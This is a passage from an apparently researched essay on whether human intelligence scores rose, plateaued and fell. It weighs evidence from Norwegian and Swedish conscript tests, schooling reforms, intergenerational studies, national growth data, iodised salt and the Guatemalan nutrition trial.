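The same reasoning applies to whole tests and the general factor. Suppose the general factor rises by 5 points, and the matrices, words and mathematics tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on it. Their scores should then rise by 4, 3.5 and 3 points. If matrices scores instead rise by 10 points and mathematics scores don't rise, a change in the general factor alone can't produce that pattern, so something specific to one or more of the tests must have changed.

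This is roughly what Nordmo and colleagues found. The rise was specific to matrices and the fall to words and mathematics, and they attribute neither to the general factor. According to *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, by the blogger Cremieux, the paper also found that the strength of the link between each test and the general factor changed over the years, and that models requiring equally able men from different years to have equal expected scores fitted the data badly.

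Cremieux concludes that the population's intelligence has hardly changed, apart from what shifts in its makeup would predict. These data can't support so strong a claim. When invariance fails, the scores can't establish whether the general factor rose, fell or stayed the same. Having only three tests makes the problem especially hard, because the answer depends on which tests researchers treat as stable. If the matrices are stable, then after 1993 the general factor was level and the skills specific to words and mathematics declined. If words and mathematics are stable, the general factor fell over that period, and a specific improvement on matrices hid the fall on that test.

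A real loss of vocabulary or arithmetic skill would matter even if the general factor didn't change, because reading requires vocabulary and many technical jobs require arithmetic. But vocabulary scores can also fall because a test includes words that nobody uses any more, even if young men still know the words they will meet in a newspaper. Researchers could distinguish a real loss from an outdated test by using answers to individual questions, but the armed forces have those records only from 2011, after the whole rise in scores and most of the fall.

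The Norwegian scores are a particularly poor guide to the people most likely to make discoveries. Helland-Riise and colleagues analysed answers from 113,671 young people tested between 2011 and 2017 and found that the matrices test is imprecise at the upper end of the scale. A change in the number of exceptional minds could therefore go unnoticed. The same paper cites research by the armed forces in which the scores predicted job performance less well than such tests usually do.

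### Falls and gains elsewhere

Germany has better evidence of a fall in reasoning itself. In 2012, 2018 and 2022, PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, included a reasoning test that gave German pupils 14 minutes to complete 16 sequences of shapes. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of 19,474 pupils and found a fall of about 5 points over the decade. The test passed checks that it measured the same ability in the same way each year, so a few outdated puzzles cannot explain the fall.

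However, most of the fall came between 2012 and 2018, when the test moved from paper to computer. Oberleiter and colleagues argue that the invariance checks rule out an effect of the format, but such checks detect only questions that have become harder relative to the others. If the computer made every puzzle slightly harder, or if pupils made less effort on all of them, the checks could not distinguish this from a loss of ability. Between 2018 and 2022, when pupils used computers both times, scores fell by only about 1.4 points.

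Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023), in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, studied 394,378 American adults who took a test online between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for matrices and for letter and number series, but rose for rotating three-dimensional shapes. Verbal reasoning changed too little to meet the threshold the researchers had set for a trend. Norwegian conscripts' scores on matrices, by contrast, held steady.

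The participants chose to visit the website, and the kind of person who did so may have changed over thirteen years. Dworak and colleagues found declines within each level of education, but graduates' average score can fall without anyone becoming less able, because graduates become a less select group as more people go to university. By contrast, Flynn and Michael Shayer reported that Americans were still gaining about 0.3 points a year between 1989 and 2014, according to Reason.

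An average can also stay level while high and low scores move apart. Dworak and colleagues describe a study of American adolescents by Platt and colleagues, which found no overall change in fluid ability between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. Over that period, the most able gained about 2.5 points a decade, while the least able lost about 3.5.

Austria borders Germany and shares its language, but scores in representative Austrian samples covering up to nineteen years rose on every subtest, and all of the subtests passed the invariance checks. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) summarises those results and adds a sample of 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers. From 1992 to 2007 these recruits' scores rose on all twelve subtests. On verbal arithmetic they rose by 2.37 points a year,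 or about 35 points in fifteen years, which is far too much to be a change in the general population. The sample included only successful applicants, so a change in who applied, or in how they prepared, is a more likely explanation.

Scores were still rising in some poorer countries after they had stopped rising in Scandinavia. Sundet cites gains in Africa and Latin America. But scores have fallen in some poorer countries too. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries and a wider one that found them in 13 countries across Africa, Europe and the Americas. Some of the wider review's data date from as early as the 1920s, so not all of these declines are recent.

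The Vienna meta-analysis, *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, links changes in scores to a country's inequality, education and access to health care, but the same conditions can accompany gains in one ability and losses in another. Speaking of "the reversal" is therefore misleading, because it implies that scores everywhere peaked and then fell for the same reason.

School results have declined more broadly. In PISA 2022, average scores across OECD countries were 15 points lower in mathematics and 10 points lower in reading than in 2018. One standard deviation in PISA is about 100 points, so the fall in mathematics is equivalent to roughly 2 IQ points. Norway's mathematics score fell by 33 points, equivalent to about 5 IQ points. School closures during the pandemic probably contributed to these declines, and PISA tests measure what pupils have learned as well as how they reason.

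In Finland and Denmark, falling scores among young men did not lead to a visible loss of literacy among adults. These were two of the first countries where psychologists reported falling intelligence scores, yet the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills found that they were the only participating countries where literacy had improved significantly over the previous decade. However, the survey covers people aged 16 to 65, so its average can rise simply because older people with less schooling pass the upper age limit.

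### Possible causes of the fall

A good explanation of the Norwegian decline has to show why it appears among men born after 1975, why it affected younger brothers more than older ones, and why scores fell on words and mathematics but not on matrices.

Outdated vocabulary fits the decline well. In Science Norway's *Our IQ is steadily declining*, Rogeberg and Sundet both point out that many of the test words were more common in the 1950s, and a younger brother grows up a few years further from that vocabulary. But the words didn't suddenly start to become outdated with boys born in 1975. The explanation works if the words had been getting harder all along and longer schooling made up for it, until schooling stopped expanding fast enough.

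The loss in mathematics probably has more to do with practice. Rogeberg mentions that recent generations grew up with calculators. RiotIQ reports that Nordmo and colleagues also point to Norwegian schools' shift from calculation by hand to mathematical concepts. If this explanation is right, the fall reflects a real loss of skill, but the exchange may have been reasonable, since pupils also gained something the test would not measure.

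Smartphones came too late to have caused the Norwegian fall. Men born between 1975 and 1989 took the test between about 1993 and 2008, and the first iPhone went on sale in 2007. Television and computer games were available early enough. A decline in reading for pleasure would hurt vocabulary more than matrices, but there is no direct evidence that the conscripts read less. Worse nutrition or health seems less likely, since it would have had to damage vocabulary and arithmetic without affecting abstract reasoning.

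Another explanation is that people have become more specialised. Oberleiter and colleagues compare this to a decathlete who starts to train for just one event. The athlete's total score rises at first, because the gains in that event outweigh the losses in the other nine, then falls as further gains become harder and the losses outweigh them. Intelligence scores would rise and then fall in the same way if each generation concentrated on a narrower set of skills, and scores on different subtests would become less closely related.

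The evidence for specialisation is mixed. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) finds that subtests became less closely related in representative samples, and proposes this as a reason for the falling scores elsewhere. Among the pilots and controllers, the relationship between subtests did not change meaningfully. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g* (2026) finds that it became slightly closer among older Europeans. Specialisation is also a rather odd explanation for the scores of 18-year-olds, most of whom have only just left a general education.

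The most convincing explanation for the Norwegian decline is that the words used in the tests became dated and conscripts had less practice at calculation. This explains why scores fell on two tests but not on the third, without assuming a hidden decline in overall ability. It doesn't explain the fall in Germany, which was in reasoning with shapes.

### Woodley's claim that inherited ability declined

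The intelligence researcher Michael Woodley proposed a different reason why discovery did not surge. In *The Social and Scientific Temporal Correlates of Genotypic Intelligence and the Flynn Effect* (2012), he argued that inherited intelligence in Western countries rose until about 1850 and has declined since, because people with lower ability had more children. On this view, better living conditions raised test scores in the twentieth century but did little for innovation, which depends on inherited ability, so innovation slowed while scores rose.

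If Woodley is right, the relevant ability was declining in the twentieth century, so the period can't be used to test whether better minds speed up innovation. For his main evidence, he estimated inherited intelligence for each decade since 1455 and compared it with the rate of important innovations relative to population. The correlation over 56 decades was about 0.87.

That number is much less impressive than it looks. Nobody gave intelligence tests in 1455 or 1850, so the estimates of inherited ability come from assumptions about who had more children and how strongly children resemble their parents. The estimates rise for four centuries and then fall. Any other series that rises over a similar period and then falls will correlate strongly with them, whatever the reason. Two straight lines that both slope upwards have a correlation of exactly 1, even if one shows the price of bread and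 the other the height of a tree. Neighbouring decades are also so alike that Woodley's 56 decades are in effect one long rise and one fall, rather than 56 separate tests.

The innovation series depends on which inventions historians consider important, and they may take decades to recognise recent ones. The count could also fall because the remaining problems are harder.

Comparing Norwegian brothers gives a more direct test of whether inherited ability has declined. Such a decline would lower scores across families but not within them, while a change in surroundings would affect both. The difference between the two trends therefore excludes the effect of surroundings, even if better schooling or nutrition had hidden a genetic decline. That difference is 0.02 points a year for men born between 1962 and 1975 and 0.01 for those born later. Differences this small could easily be due to chance;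 if real, they would amount to a loss of one or two points in a century.

The process Woodley describes also seems to have been absent in these generations. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found no sign that less able men or women were having more children, and among men, the more able had more. Sundet found almost no correlation (about 0.02) between a father's score and his number of children.

These results cover only a few recent decades in one country, so they don't exclude a decline elsewhere, such as in nineteenth-century Britain. Even a small decline could matter. If the average fell by 2 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above 150 would drop by almost two fifths. But the evidence for such a decline is a correlation between two long trends, and researchers have found almost no decline where they could look for it directly.

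### What a plateau implies

A feedback loop below the threshold would produce a plateau, because each round adds less than the one before. Norway's early surge, slower rise and peak look a little like this.

But the scores would look much the same without feedback. Better food, free health care and secondary education can each lift scores once, and when nearly everyone has them, scores stop rising. The Norwegian figures fit this simpler account better. The largest gains went to boys from the poorest and largest families, and much of the rise came from the disappearance of low scores, so there was less left to gain once few boys were badly deprived. Oberleiter and colleagues make a similar point about the countries where scores fell first, which were among the richest.

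Feedback explains the fall even less well. A feedback loop that has levelled off declines only if its original cause weakens or something else pushes scores down. Norwegian scores changed direction within a few birth years, far faster than a loop could turn them if each round takes a generation. Something outside the loop must have changed, whether in schools, in habits or in how well a 1954 vocabulary test suited the people taking it.

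The plateau is therefore very weak evidence of how strong the feedback was. To measure that, researchers would have to find people who became more able because of an outside change, and see whether their children did better than the children of similar people who missed it. Laws that kept some pupils in school longer than others come close to allowing this comparison.

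## Longer compulsory schooling and its effect on the next generation

People who spend more years at school score higher on intelligence tests, but school may not be the cause. Able children find schoolwork easier and tend to stay on longer, so the correlation would exist even if lessons had no effect on scores. To separate the two explanations, researchers look for pupils who got extra schooling for a reason unrelated to their ability, such as a new law that took effect in some places before others.

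### Norway's two extra years

Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Children started school at seven, so the two added years covered ages 14 to 16, approximately. Each municipality switched after a national committee approved its plan, so for more than a decade boys in some municipalities had to stay at school while boys of the same age in others could leave.

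Brinch and Galloway, in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores* (2012), combined the dates of the switch with the conscript test scores of 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958. They compared changes in scores rather than levels, so it makes no difference if boys in one municipality were more able to begin with. If the average score rises by 1 point in a municipality that introduces the reform, and by 0.4 points over the same years in one that does not, then 0.4 points are the general trend and the other 0.6 are the effect of the reform.

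The reform raised the average score by about 0.6 points. The effect is small because most boys already stayed at school for more than seven years, so the law added only 0.16 years to average schooling. Dividing 0.6 by 0.16 gives about 3.7 points for each additional year. Simply comparing men with more and less schooling gives 5.1 points a year. If a year of school helps everyone equally, roughly a quarter of that 5.1-point difference arises because more able boys stayed at school longer.

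Municipalities chose when to switch to longer schooling, so the estimate would be too high if places where scores were already rising had switched first. Brinch and Galloway checked this by pretending that each municipality had switched two years earlier or later. These imaginary reforms had no significant effect. Other ways of allowing for local trends, and for boys who got some of the new schooling early, gave estimates of 2.4 to 4.7 points per extra year of schooling.

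The estimate of 3.7 points per year of school also assumes that the reform raised scores only by keeping boys in school longer. But the reform also gave every municipality the same academic curriculum, and before it many rural boys lived too far from an academic middle school to attend one. If the new curriculum raised the scores of boys who would have stayed in school anyway, a year of school by itself adds less than 3.7 points.

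Norwegian scores rose by about 1.6 points over these birth years, and Brinch and Galloway attribute more than a third of the rise to the reform. The true share is probably a little lower, because about a quarter of the men lived in municipalities that adopted the reform before or after this period, where it could not add to the rise. Still, few researchers have traced so much of a Flynn effect to one identified cause.

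### How much a year of school adds

*How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people. The studies used three methods to account for the tendency of able children to stay in school longer.

| Method | What researchers compare | Average age at the test | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier score | People with equal childhood scores who left school at different ages | 63 | 1.2 points |
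| Change in the law | People who faced different school-leaving rules | 48 | 2.1 points |
| Birthday cutoff | Children of nearly the same age in different school years | 10 | 5.2 points |

The large gain from the birthday method is probably the least relevant to discovery. Nearly half of its tests covered reading, arithmetic and other skills that schools teach directly. A year of school added 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also found no study of this kind that followed the children into adulthood, so the gains may not last.

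Studies that match people on an earlier score have a different problem, because one childhood test measures ability imperfectly and some of the people who stayed at school longer were abler than their scores indicated. The estimated gain in these studies also shrinks with age, from about 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83, while in the studies of new laws it did not shrink significantly even among people around 70. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that longer schooling leads to more complex jobs, which help people keep what they gained.

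The average across all three methods is 3.4 points per year of schooling. Average schooling worldwide rose by about eight years between 1870 and 2010, which would account for 27 points, nearly the whole recorded rise in intelligence scores, if every year added the same amount. This can't be assumed, because nobody has rigorously tested whether the gains add up over many years of school, and later years may well add less than earlier ones. The legal changes also mostly made teenagers who would have left school early stay slightly longer. They did little for boys who already planned to go to university, as most future scientists did.

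### General ability or particular skills

If school raises the general factor of intelligence, pupils should improve on every mental test, and most on the tests that load most heavily on that factor. They may learn more words without getting better at solving puzzles if school teaches particular skills instead.

*The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth, 2012) supports the second possibility. The Swedish armed forces tested almost all young men at around 18 and assigned each a test date based on his birthday, parish and expected year of graduation. Among men alike in all three respects, the date was effectively random, so some had spent several more weeks in class than others when they took the test. The study used these differences to estimate the effect of school days on test scores among pupils in their final years of academic high school.

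Ten extra days of school raised scores by 1.1 percent of a standard deviation on a synonyms test and 0.8 percent on a test of technical understanding. Over a school year of 180 days, that amounts to about 3 and 2 IQ points, respectively. Days outside school had almost no effect on either test. Extra school days made no difference on the tests of logic and spatial reasoning, although those scores rose slightly with age. Pupils with good and bad grades gained about equally, so the benefits of school aren't limited to those who would otherwise leave early.

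However, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found that changes in the law raised scores on fluid tests by 2.3 points for each year of school, compared with 1.0 on crystallised tests. The difference is within the margin of error, but it doesn't support the idea that school teaches only words and facts. The two results may differ because they concern different stages of education. A few more weeks of school at 18 can add some vocabulary, while an extra year at 15 may introduce a pupil to algebra or abstract argument.

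Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, examined whether schooling affects the general factor itself. They studied 1,091 Scots who took ten varied cognitive tests at about 70, most of whom had also taken an intelligence test at 11. They compared three statistical models. In the first, schooling affected the later scores only through the general factor. The second added direct effects on some of the tests. The third, which fitted the data best, had only direct effects and none on the general factor.

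That model still linked schooling to better scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly the test of memory for a story. Schooling was therefore associated with a wide range of skills, although they did not improve in the proportions that a rise in the general factor would produce. Differences in ambition or family background may explain part of the link, because no one assigned these Scots to stay at school.

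Dickens (2007), in *What is g?*, argues that such patterns don't rule out real gains in intelligence, though some psychologists conclude that they do. In his model, the general factor arises because people who are good at one mental task enter schools and jobs where they practise many others. He compares this to basketball, in which tall players get more practice and coaching, and so become better at dribbling and passing too. If games became twice as long, players' endurance would improve far more than their other skills, just as sprinting improves without the high jump in Flynn's example. But they would still be better players than before, particularly under the new rules.

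Particular skills can also help a researcher. Someone who has learned statistics can find an error that a quicker thinker without statistics would miss. The Scottish result therefore casts doubt on schooling as a way to raise every mental ability at once, but provides little evidence about whether schooling helps people make discoveries.

### Swedish families and the skills that paid

Schools and parents also choose which skills to develop, partly based on what employers reward. In *Labor Market Returns and the Evolution of Cognitive Skills*, Hermo, Päällysaho and colleagues (2022) linked the conscript scores of Swedish men born between 1962 and 1975 to their later earnings. The average logic score rose by 4.4 percentile points, roughly 1.7 IQ points for someone in the middle of the range, while vocabulary fell by 2.9 percentile points.

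Vocabulary also became less valuable in the labour market. Each additional percentile point on the vocabulary test was associated with lifetime earnings about 0.16 percent higher for men born in 1962, but only 0.09 percent higher for men born in 1975. The figure for logic fell less sharply, from 0.48 to 0.40 percent, so it went from three times the vocabulary figure to more than four times.

Hermo and colleagues built a model in which families divide limited time and effort between logic and vocabulary according to the financial reward for each. They estimate that if those rewards had stayed at their 1962 levels, logic scores would have risen by only 2.8 points, and vocabulary scores would have risen by 3.0 points instead of falling. By this estimate, changing rewards explain about 37 percent of the rise in logic and the entire fall in vocabulary.

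The estimate depends on how families compare the rewards for the two skills. The model assumes that they respond to the ratio, which rose. The difference hardly changed, from 0.32 to 0.31 percentage points, and Hermo and colleagues accept that a model based on differences would probably lead to another conclusion. They also assume that better health, nutrition and teaching would have improved both skills in the same proportion.

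Some of the other evidence doesn't depend on the model. Parents of children born more recently put more weight on reasoning and less on knowing facts. In 1980, the Swedish primary curriculum added the goal that pupils formulate their own scientific questions, which was missing in 1962 and 1969. But parents' recollections of what their own primary schools had emphasised showed no clear trend.

The fall in word scores among Norwegian conscripts might have a similar cause, though nobody has applied this method to the Norwegian data. The Swedish results also suggest that discovery could affect ability without new medicine or teaching methods. If new technology made reasoning more valuable, families would have had a reason to train it. This explanation is only a possibility, because Hermo and colleagues do not establish why the rewards changed.

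### How ability and surroundings reinforce each other

People who become a little more able may then choose surroundings that make them more able still. *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (Flynn and Dickens, 2001) presents a model of this process, built to reconcile two findings. Identical twins raised in separate homes grow up to have very similar scores, which seems to leave little room for surroundings to matter. Yet average scores rose by up to 20 points in a generation, far too quickly for genes to be the cause.

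If genes account for 75 percent of the variance in IQ and surroundings for the other 25 percent, the effects of surroundings have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.25 = 7.5 points. A gain of 20 points would require the average person's surroundings to improve by 2.7 standard deviations. The new generation's average home and school would have to be better than about 99.6 percent of those a generation earlier, which is hard to believe.

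Flynn and Dickens reply that estimates of genetic influence from twin studies include much of the effect of surroundings. A child with a slight genetic advantage does a bit better at school, enjoys it, reads more and joins a more demanding class, all of which increase the advantage. An identical twin raised apart tends to find similar books and classes. The twins end up alike partly because of their surroundings, but the whole similarity counts as genetic in the study's estimate.

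A simplified version of the model fits on one line:

A = g + u + mA + kĀ

A person's ability, A, is measured in IQ points above or below the starting average. The genetic contribution is g, and u is any outside influence, such as a better school. The term mA is what people gain from the surroundings that their own ability brings them, and kĀ is what they gain from the average ability, Ā, of the people around them.

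Suppose m is 0.5. If one person gets lasting outside help worth one point, Ā does not change, and that person's ability eventually rises by 1/(1 − m), or two points, as in the earlier feedback sum. This factor of two is the individual multiplier. A genetic advantage of 5 points grows to 10 in the same way, and a twin study would attribute all 10 points to genes.

If everyone gets the same help, the average also rises, and the social multiplier adds to the gain as people keep up with more able classmates and colleagues. If k is 0.3, each round of gains is 0.8 times the previous one, and the total gain eventually reaches 1/(1 − m − k), or five points.

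| Point reached | One person gets help | Everyone gets help |
|---|---|---|
| First gain | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one return | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| After two returns | 1.75 | 2.44 |
| After three returns | 1.88 | 2.95 |
| Eventual gain | 2.00 | 5.00 |

With these values, an outside improvement of only 4 points would raise a whole population's scores by 20. The model doesn't identify the cause, so Flynn and Dickens only tentatively suggest triggers, such as smaller families, more demanding jobs and more challenging leisure.

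Researchers can't work out the size of the multiplier from a rise in scores alone either. An outside influence of 4 points with a multiplier of 5 produces the same 20-point rise as an influence of 10 points with a multiplier of 2. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure the outside influence separately. But m and k must add up to less than one, since human scores have shown nothing like runaway growth.

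In the model, the effects of outside help fade after it stops, because children with weaker skills gradually return to less demanding surroundings. Flynn and Dickens use this to explain why gains from preschool programmes tend to fade. Parents' influence weakens in a similar way as children grow up and choose their own surroundings, and Dickens notes that differences between family homes explain almost none of the variance in adult ability. The multiplier could therefore be large within a generation even if parents pass little of their gain to their children.

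### Did better-schooled parents have abler children?

In *Why the Apple Doesn't Fall Far* (2005), Black, Devereux and Salvanes used the same Norwegian reform to test whether parents' schooling affects their children's schooling. Parents with more schooling tend to have children with more schooling, but they may also pass on genes, money or ambition. The staggered reform let the economists isolate schooling that parents got only because of where and when they grew up.

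Parents' additional compulsory schooling had little measurable effect on how long their children stayed at school. The only statistically significant effect was that of mothers' schooling on their sons' schooling. Black and colleagues concluded that the usual correlation between parents' and children's education comes mainly from inherited ability and other family characteristics rather than from parents' education itself.

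This is evidence against a strong loop, but it isn't a direct test of ability, because a mother's education might improve her child's reasoning without keeping the child at school longer. The reform also changed average schooling so little that the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

In *Parental Education and Offspring Outcomes* (2014), Lundborg, Nilsson and Rooth studied a similar reform in Sweden using a better measure, the sons' scores on the conscript tests. Mothers' additional schooling raised their sons' cognitive scores and improved their health. Fathers' schooling had little effect, although the reform had lengthened it just as much. A likely reason is that mothers in that generation spent far more time with young children.

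Studies from other countries also find some benefit. Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens reported in *The Intergenerational Effects of Compulsory Schooling* (2006) that American children were less likely to repeat a school year if the law had kept their parents in school longer. In England, where the leaving age rose from 15 to 16 in 1972, Dickson, Gregg and Robinson found that the children of affected parents did better in assessments from age 4 to 16. The gain was about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be 1.5 points on an IQ scale, but these were school assessments, not intelligence tests.

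In *The Causal Effect of Parents' Schooling on Children's Schooling* (2011), Holmlund, Lindahl and Plug tried to reconcile the conflicting estimates by comparing the main research methods on one set of Swedish records. They concluded that parents' schooling has a modest effect on their children's schooling, and that most of the association between the two reflects which people get more schooling.

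Comparing these results with the threshold for runaway growth requires knowing what share of the parents' gain reappears in their children. Suppose a year of school adds 3 points to both parents, and this raises their children's scores by 1 point. The share is then a third, and the original 3 points grow to 4.5 over all later generations.

None of these studies tested both generations, so they don't measure that share directly. But fathers' schooling had little or no effect and mothers' had a modest one, so the share is probably well below the threshold of one. This loop also works through upbringing and requires no new discoveries, so a low share here doesn't rule out a larger return from a loop that works through better medicine or better teaching methods.

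### Schooling and national growth

If schooling made whole populations more capable, countries that expanded it fastest should have become more productive. Suppose each year of school raises a worker's wages by 10 percent because the worker produces more, and labour earns two thirds of national income. A country that adds four years to its workers' average schooling should then produce about 27 percent more per worker. Spread over 25 years, this is roughly one percentage point of extra growth a year, which should be visible in national statistics.

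The economist Lant Pritchett found no association between the growth of schooling and the growth of output per worker in *Where Has All the Education Gone?* (2001). He offered three explanations, and different ones may apply in different countries. Schools may have taught very little. The number of educated workers may have grown faster than the demand for them. Or educated workers may have gone into work that paid well but produced nothing, such as extracting bribes in an oversized bureaucracy.

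Poor data could also have hidden a real effect. If one survey overstates a country's average schooling by half a year and the next understates it by half a year, the measured change is a year too low. Over a short period, errors of this size can be larger than the true change. Krueger and Lindahl made this criticism in *Education for Growth* (2001) and found a positive association between schooling and growth once they allowed for the errors. Cohen and Soto later reached a similar result with better data.

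Expected economic growth may also lead people to stay at school longer, because their education will pay more. Bils and Klenow argued this in *Does Schooling Cause Growth?* (2000), and estimated that the effect of schooling on growth could explain less than a third of the association between the two.

Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann addressed the puzzle by measuring what pupils had learned instead of how many years they had spent in school. They collected international mathematics and science scores for 50 countries and compared them with economic growth from 1960 to 2000. Countries whose scores were one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points a year faster. Once they accounted for scores, years of schooling explained almost none of the remaining difference in growth. This fits Pritchett's suggestion that many schools taught little, since a measure based on years counts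 a year in a bad school the same as a year in a good one.

The weakest part of this comparison is its timing. Hanushek and Woessmann averaged scores from tests held between 1964 and 2003, so many of the scores came from late in the period of growth they were supposed to explain. Pupils tested late could not have affected growth in the 1960s, although growth could have paid for their schools. Komatsu and Rappleye (2017) compared the same scores with growth in later years and found a much weaker relationship. Hanushek and Woessmann had tried to address the direction of causation in other ways, for example by showing that immigrants to the United States earned more if they came from countries with high scores, but only if they had gone to school there rather than in America. This is good evidence that the skills are useful to workers, but it doesn't establish their effect on national growth.

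The history of intelligence scores also gives a reason to doubt that the two percentage points would apply to every country at once. A rise of 30 IQ points is two standard deviations, so if the relationship held over time as it does between countries, annual growth in the richest countries should have risen by about four percentage points over the twentieth century. Instead, American income per person grew at around 2 percent a year for most of the century. Part of the mismatch arises because mathematics scores improved much less than scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices. But younger American pupils still gained roughly 7 points in mathematics between 1973 and 2000, and even that would imply annual growth almost one percentage point higher.

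A likely explanation is that skilled workers help a poorer country adopt machines and methods that others have already invented. South Korea could grow very quickly this way while it was catching up. Growth in countries already using the best methods depended on new discoveries, and a more skilled workforce doesn't necessarily make discoveries as fast as it can adopt existing methods.

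## Iodised salt and better nutrition in childhood

Food and poisons can affect the brain while it is still growing, whereas extra schooling trains a brain that has already formed. In the twentieth century, governments and companies changed what whole populations of young children ate and breathed. Of all the ways people have raised human ability, these changes come closest to improving the brain itself.

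### How a shortage of iodine harms the brain

The thyroid, a gland in the neck, makes hormones from the iodine in food. These hormones control how the body uses energy and, before birth, how dense the brain's networks of nerve cells become. Early in pregnancy the fetus can't make these hormones and depends on its mother's supply. If she lacks iodine, the networks develop poorly, and giving the child iodine later doesn't undo the damage. *When It Rains It Pours* (Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, 2018) cites medical research linking iodine shortage in the first three months of pregnancy to a permanently lower IQ. The paper cautions that this research consists of correlations and animal experiments, so it can't establish how large the effect is in people.

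An adult needs only about 150 micrograms of iodine a day, the amount in half a teaspoon of iodised salt, and a pregnant woman needs about 200. Seafood, some kinds of milk and leafy vegetables contain iodine, but people who live far from the sea or on eroded mountain soils can easily get too little. The visible sign of a shortage is goitre, a swelling of the thyroid.

### American salt from 1924

In 1917, the scientist David Marine and his colleagues began giving iodine syrup to schoolgirls in Ohio and found that it prevented goitre. Army doctors at the time were finding goitre in many recruits, including about 24 percent of those from one Michigan county. Michigan's medical society persuaded local salt makers to add iodine, and the new salt reached the state's shops on 1 May 1924. Morton Salt, the country's largest producer, began selling it nationwide a few months later. By 1930, iodised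 salt outsold plain salt eight to one.

The doctors wanted to prevent goitre, and nobody ran a trial of the salt's effect on children's intelligence. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, estimated the effect from the records of two world wars. Medical examinations from the First World War showed which areas had the most goitre, and therefore the least iodine, before 1924. In the Second World War, the army gave recruits a classification test and tended to send high scorers to the Air Forces. The share of men from a given area and birth year who went to the Air Forces is therefore a rough measure of how well that group scored.

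Like the study of Norway's school reform, this one compares changes rather than levels. If iodine raised scores, the share of men joining the Air Forces should rise more in areas with a lot of goitre than in areas with little, starting with men born around 1924. A change in the army's need for airmen would affect both kinds of area, so it can't explain a larger rise in the areas with a lot of goitre.

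The iodine added to salt cost almost nothing, and Feyrer and colleagues estimated that it raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. If the other three quarters gained nothing, the national average rose by 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 points, slightly more than the typical Flynn effect gain over a decade.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The researchers estimated IQ gains from where the army sent men, so any error in converting those assignments into IQ points changes the estimate. The salt also harmed some people. Feyrer and colleagues found that deaths from thyroid disease jumped after 1924, mostly among older people in iodine-deficient areas, whose thyroids had adapted to a lifelong shortage.

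### What the gain did for work and pay

Adhvaryu and colleagues used the same approach to study later careers. They compared Americans born in 1920–23 with those born in 1924–27 and 1928–31, in states with high and low rates of goitre, and followed them through the censuses of 1950 to 1980. Better access to iodine before birth raised income by 11 percent and the share of people in the labour force by 0.68 percentage points.

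Most of this came from young women, who were more likely to take jobs. Women's incomes rose by 15 percent, while working men's rose by only about 1 percent. A 1 percent rise is hard to reconcile with a gain of 15 IQ points in the worst-affected quarter of the population. State averages dilute the effect, because every state also had people who got enough iodine, and men's pay in those decades may have depended little on the skills the army tested. The 15-point estimate may also be too high.

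Schooling increased by only about two weeks. Adhvaryu and colleagues suggest that greater ability made school more rewarding but also raised what young people could earn if they left, and that the two effects nearly cancelled out. Even if iodine improved these children's minds, it didn't keep many more of them in education long enough to become scientists.

### Two drinks in four Guatemalan villages

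Unlike the American evidence, the evidence from Guatemala comes from a planned experiment. In 1969, the Institute of Nutrition of Central America and Panama (INCAP) began testing whether better food speeds up children's mental development. It chose two large and two small villages in eastern Guatemala, where malnutrition was common, and randomly picked one of each size to receive *atole*, a sweet, gritty porridge drink made with vegetable protein and dried milk. Conacaste and San Juan got atole, while Santo Domingo and Espíritu Santo got *fresco*, a fruit-flavoured drink with no protein and about a third of the calories.

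INCAP gave fresco to the other two villages because visiting a feeding centre every day and meeting researchers and other children there might stimulate a child even if the food had no effect. Anyone in the four villages could have their village's drink twice a day and get free medical care. The trial ran until 1977 and included 2,392 children under seven. When it began, about 45 percent of three-year-olds were severely stunted, meaning far too short for their age. By the end, the figure had fallen below 20 percent in the atole villages and had not changed in the fresco villages.

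Researchers found many of the participants again in 2002–04, when they were between 25 and 42. *The Impact of Improving Nutrition During Early Childhood on Education* (Maluccio, Hoddinott and colleagues) examined the effects on schooling and test scores, and *Effect of a Nutritional Intervention During Early Childhood on Economic Productivity* (Hoddinott, Maluccio and colleagues, 2008) examined the effects on earnings. Both papers measured the difference between the atole and fresco villages, then subtracted the same difference among villagers who were the wrong age to benefit.

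| Adult outcome | Women who had atole available when very young | Men who had atole available when very young |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 1.2 more grades | No effect |
| Reading comprehension | 0.25 standard deviations higher | 0.25 standard deviations higher |
| Raven's matrices | 0.25 standard deviations higher | 0.25 standard deviations higher |
| Hourly pay | No significant effect | 46 percent higher |

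A quarter of a standard deviation is nearly 4 points on an IQ scale. Men gained as much as women on both tests without completing any more grades, so longer schooling can't be the whole explanation. Men's pay rose only if they could get atole before the age of three. Most of the women did low-productivity work such as processing crops, which may be why better scores didn't raise their pay.

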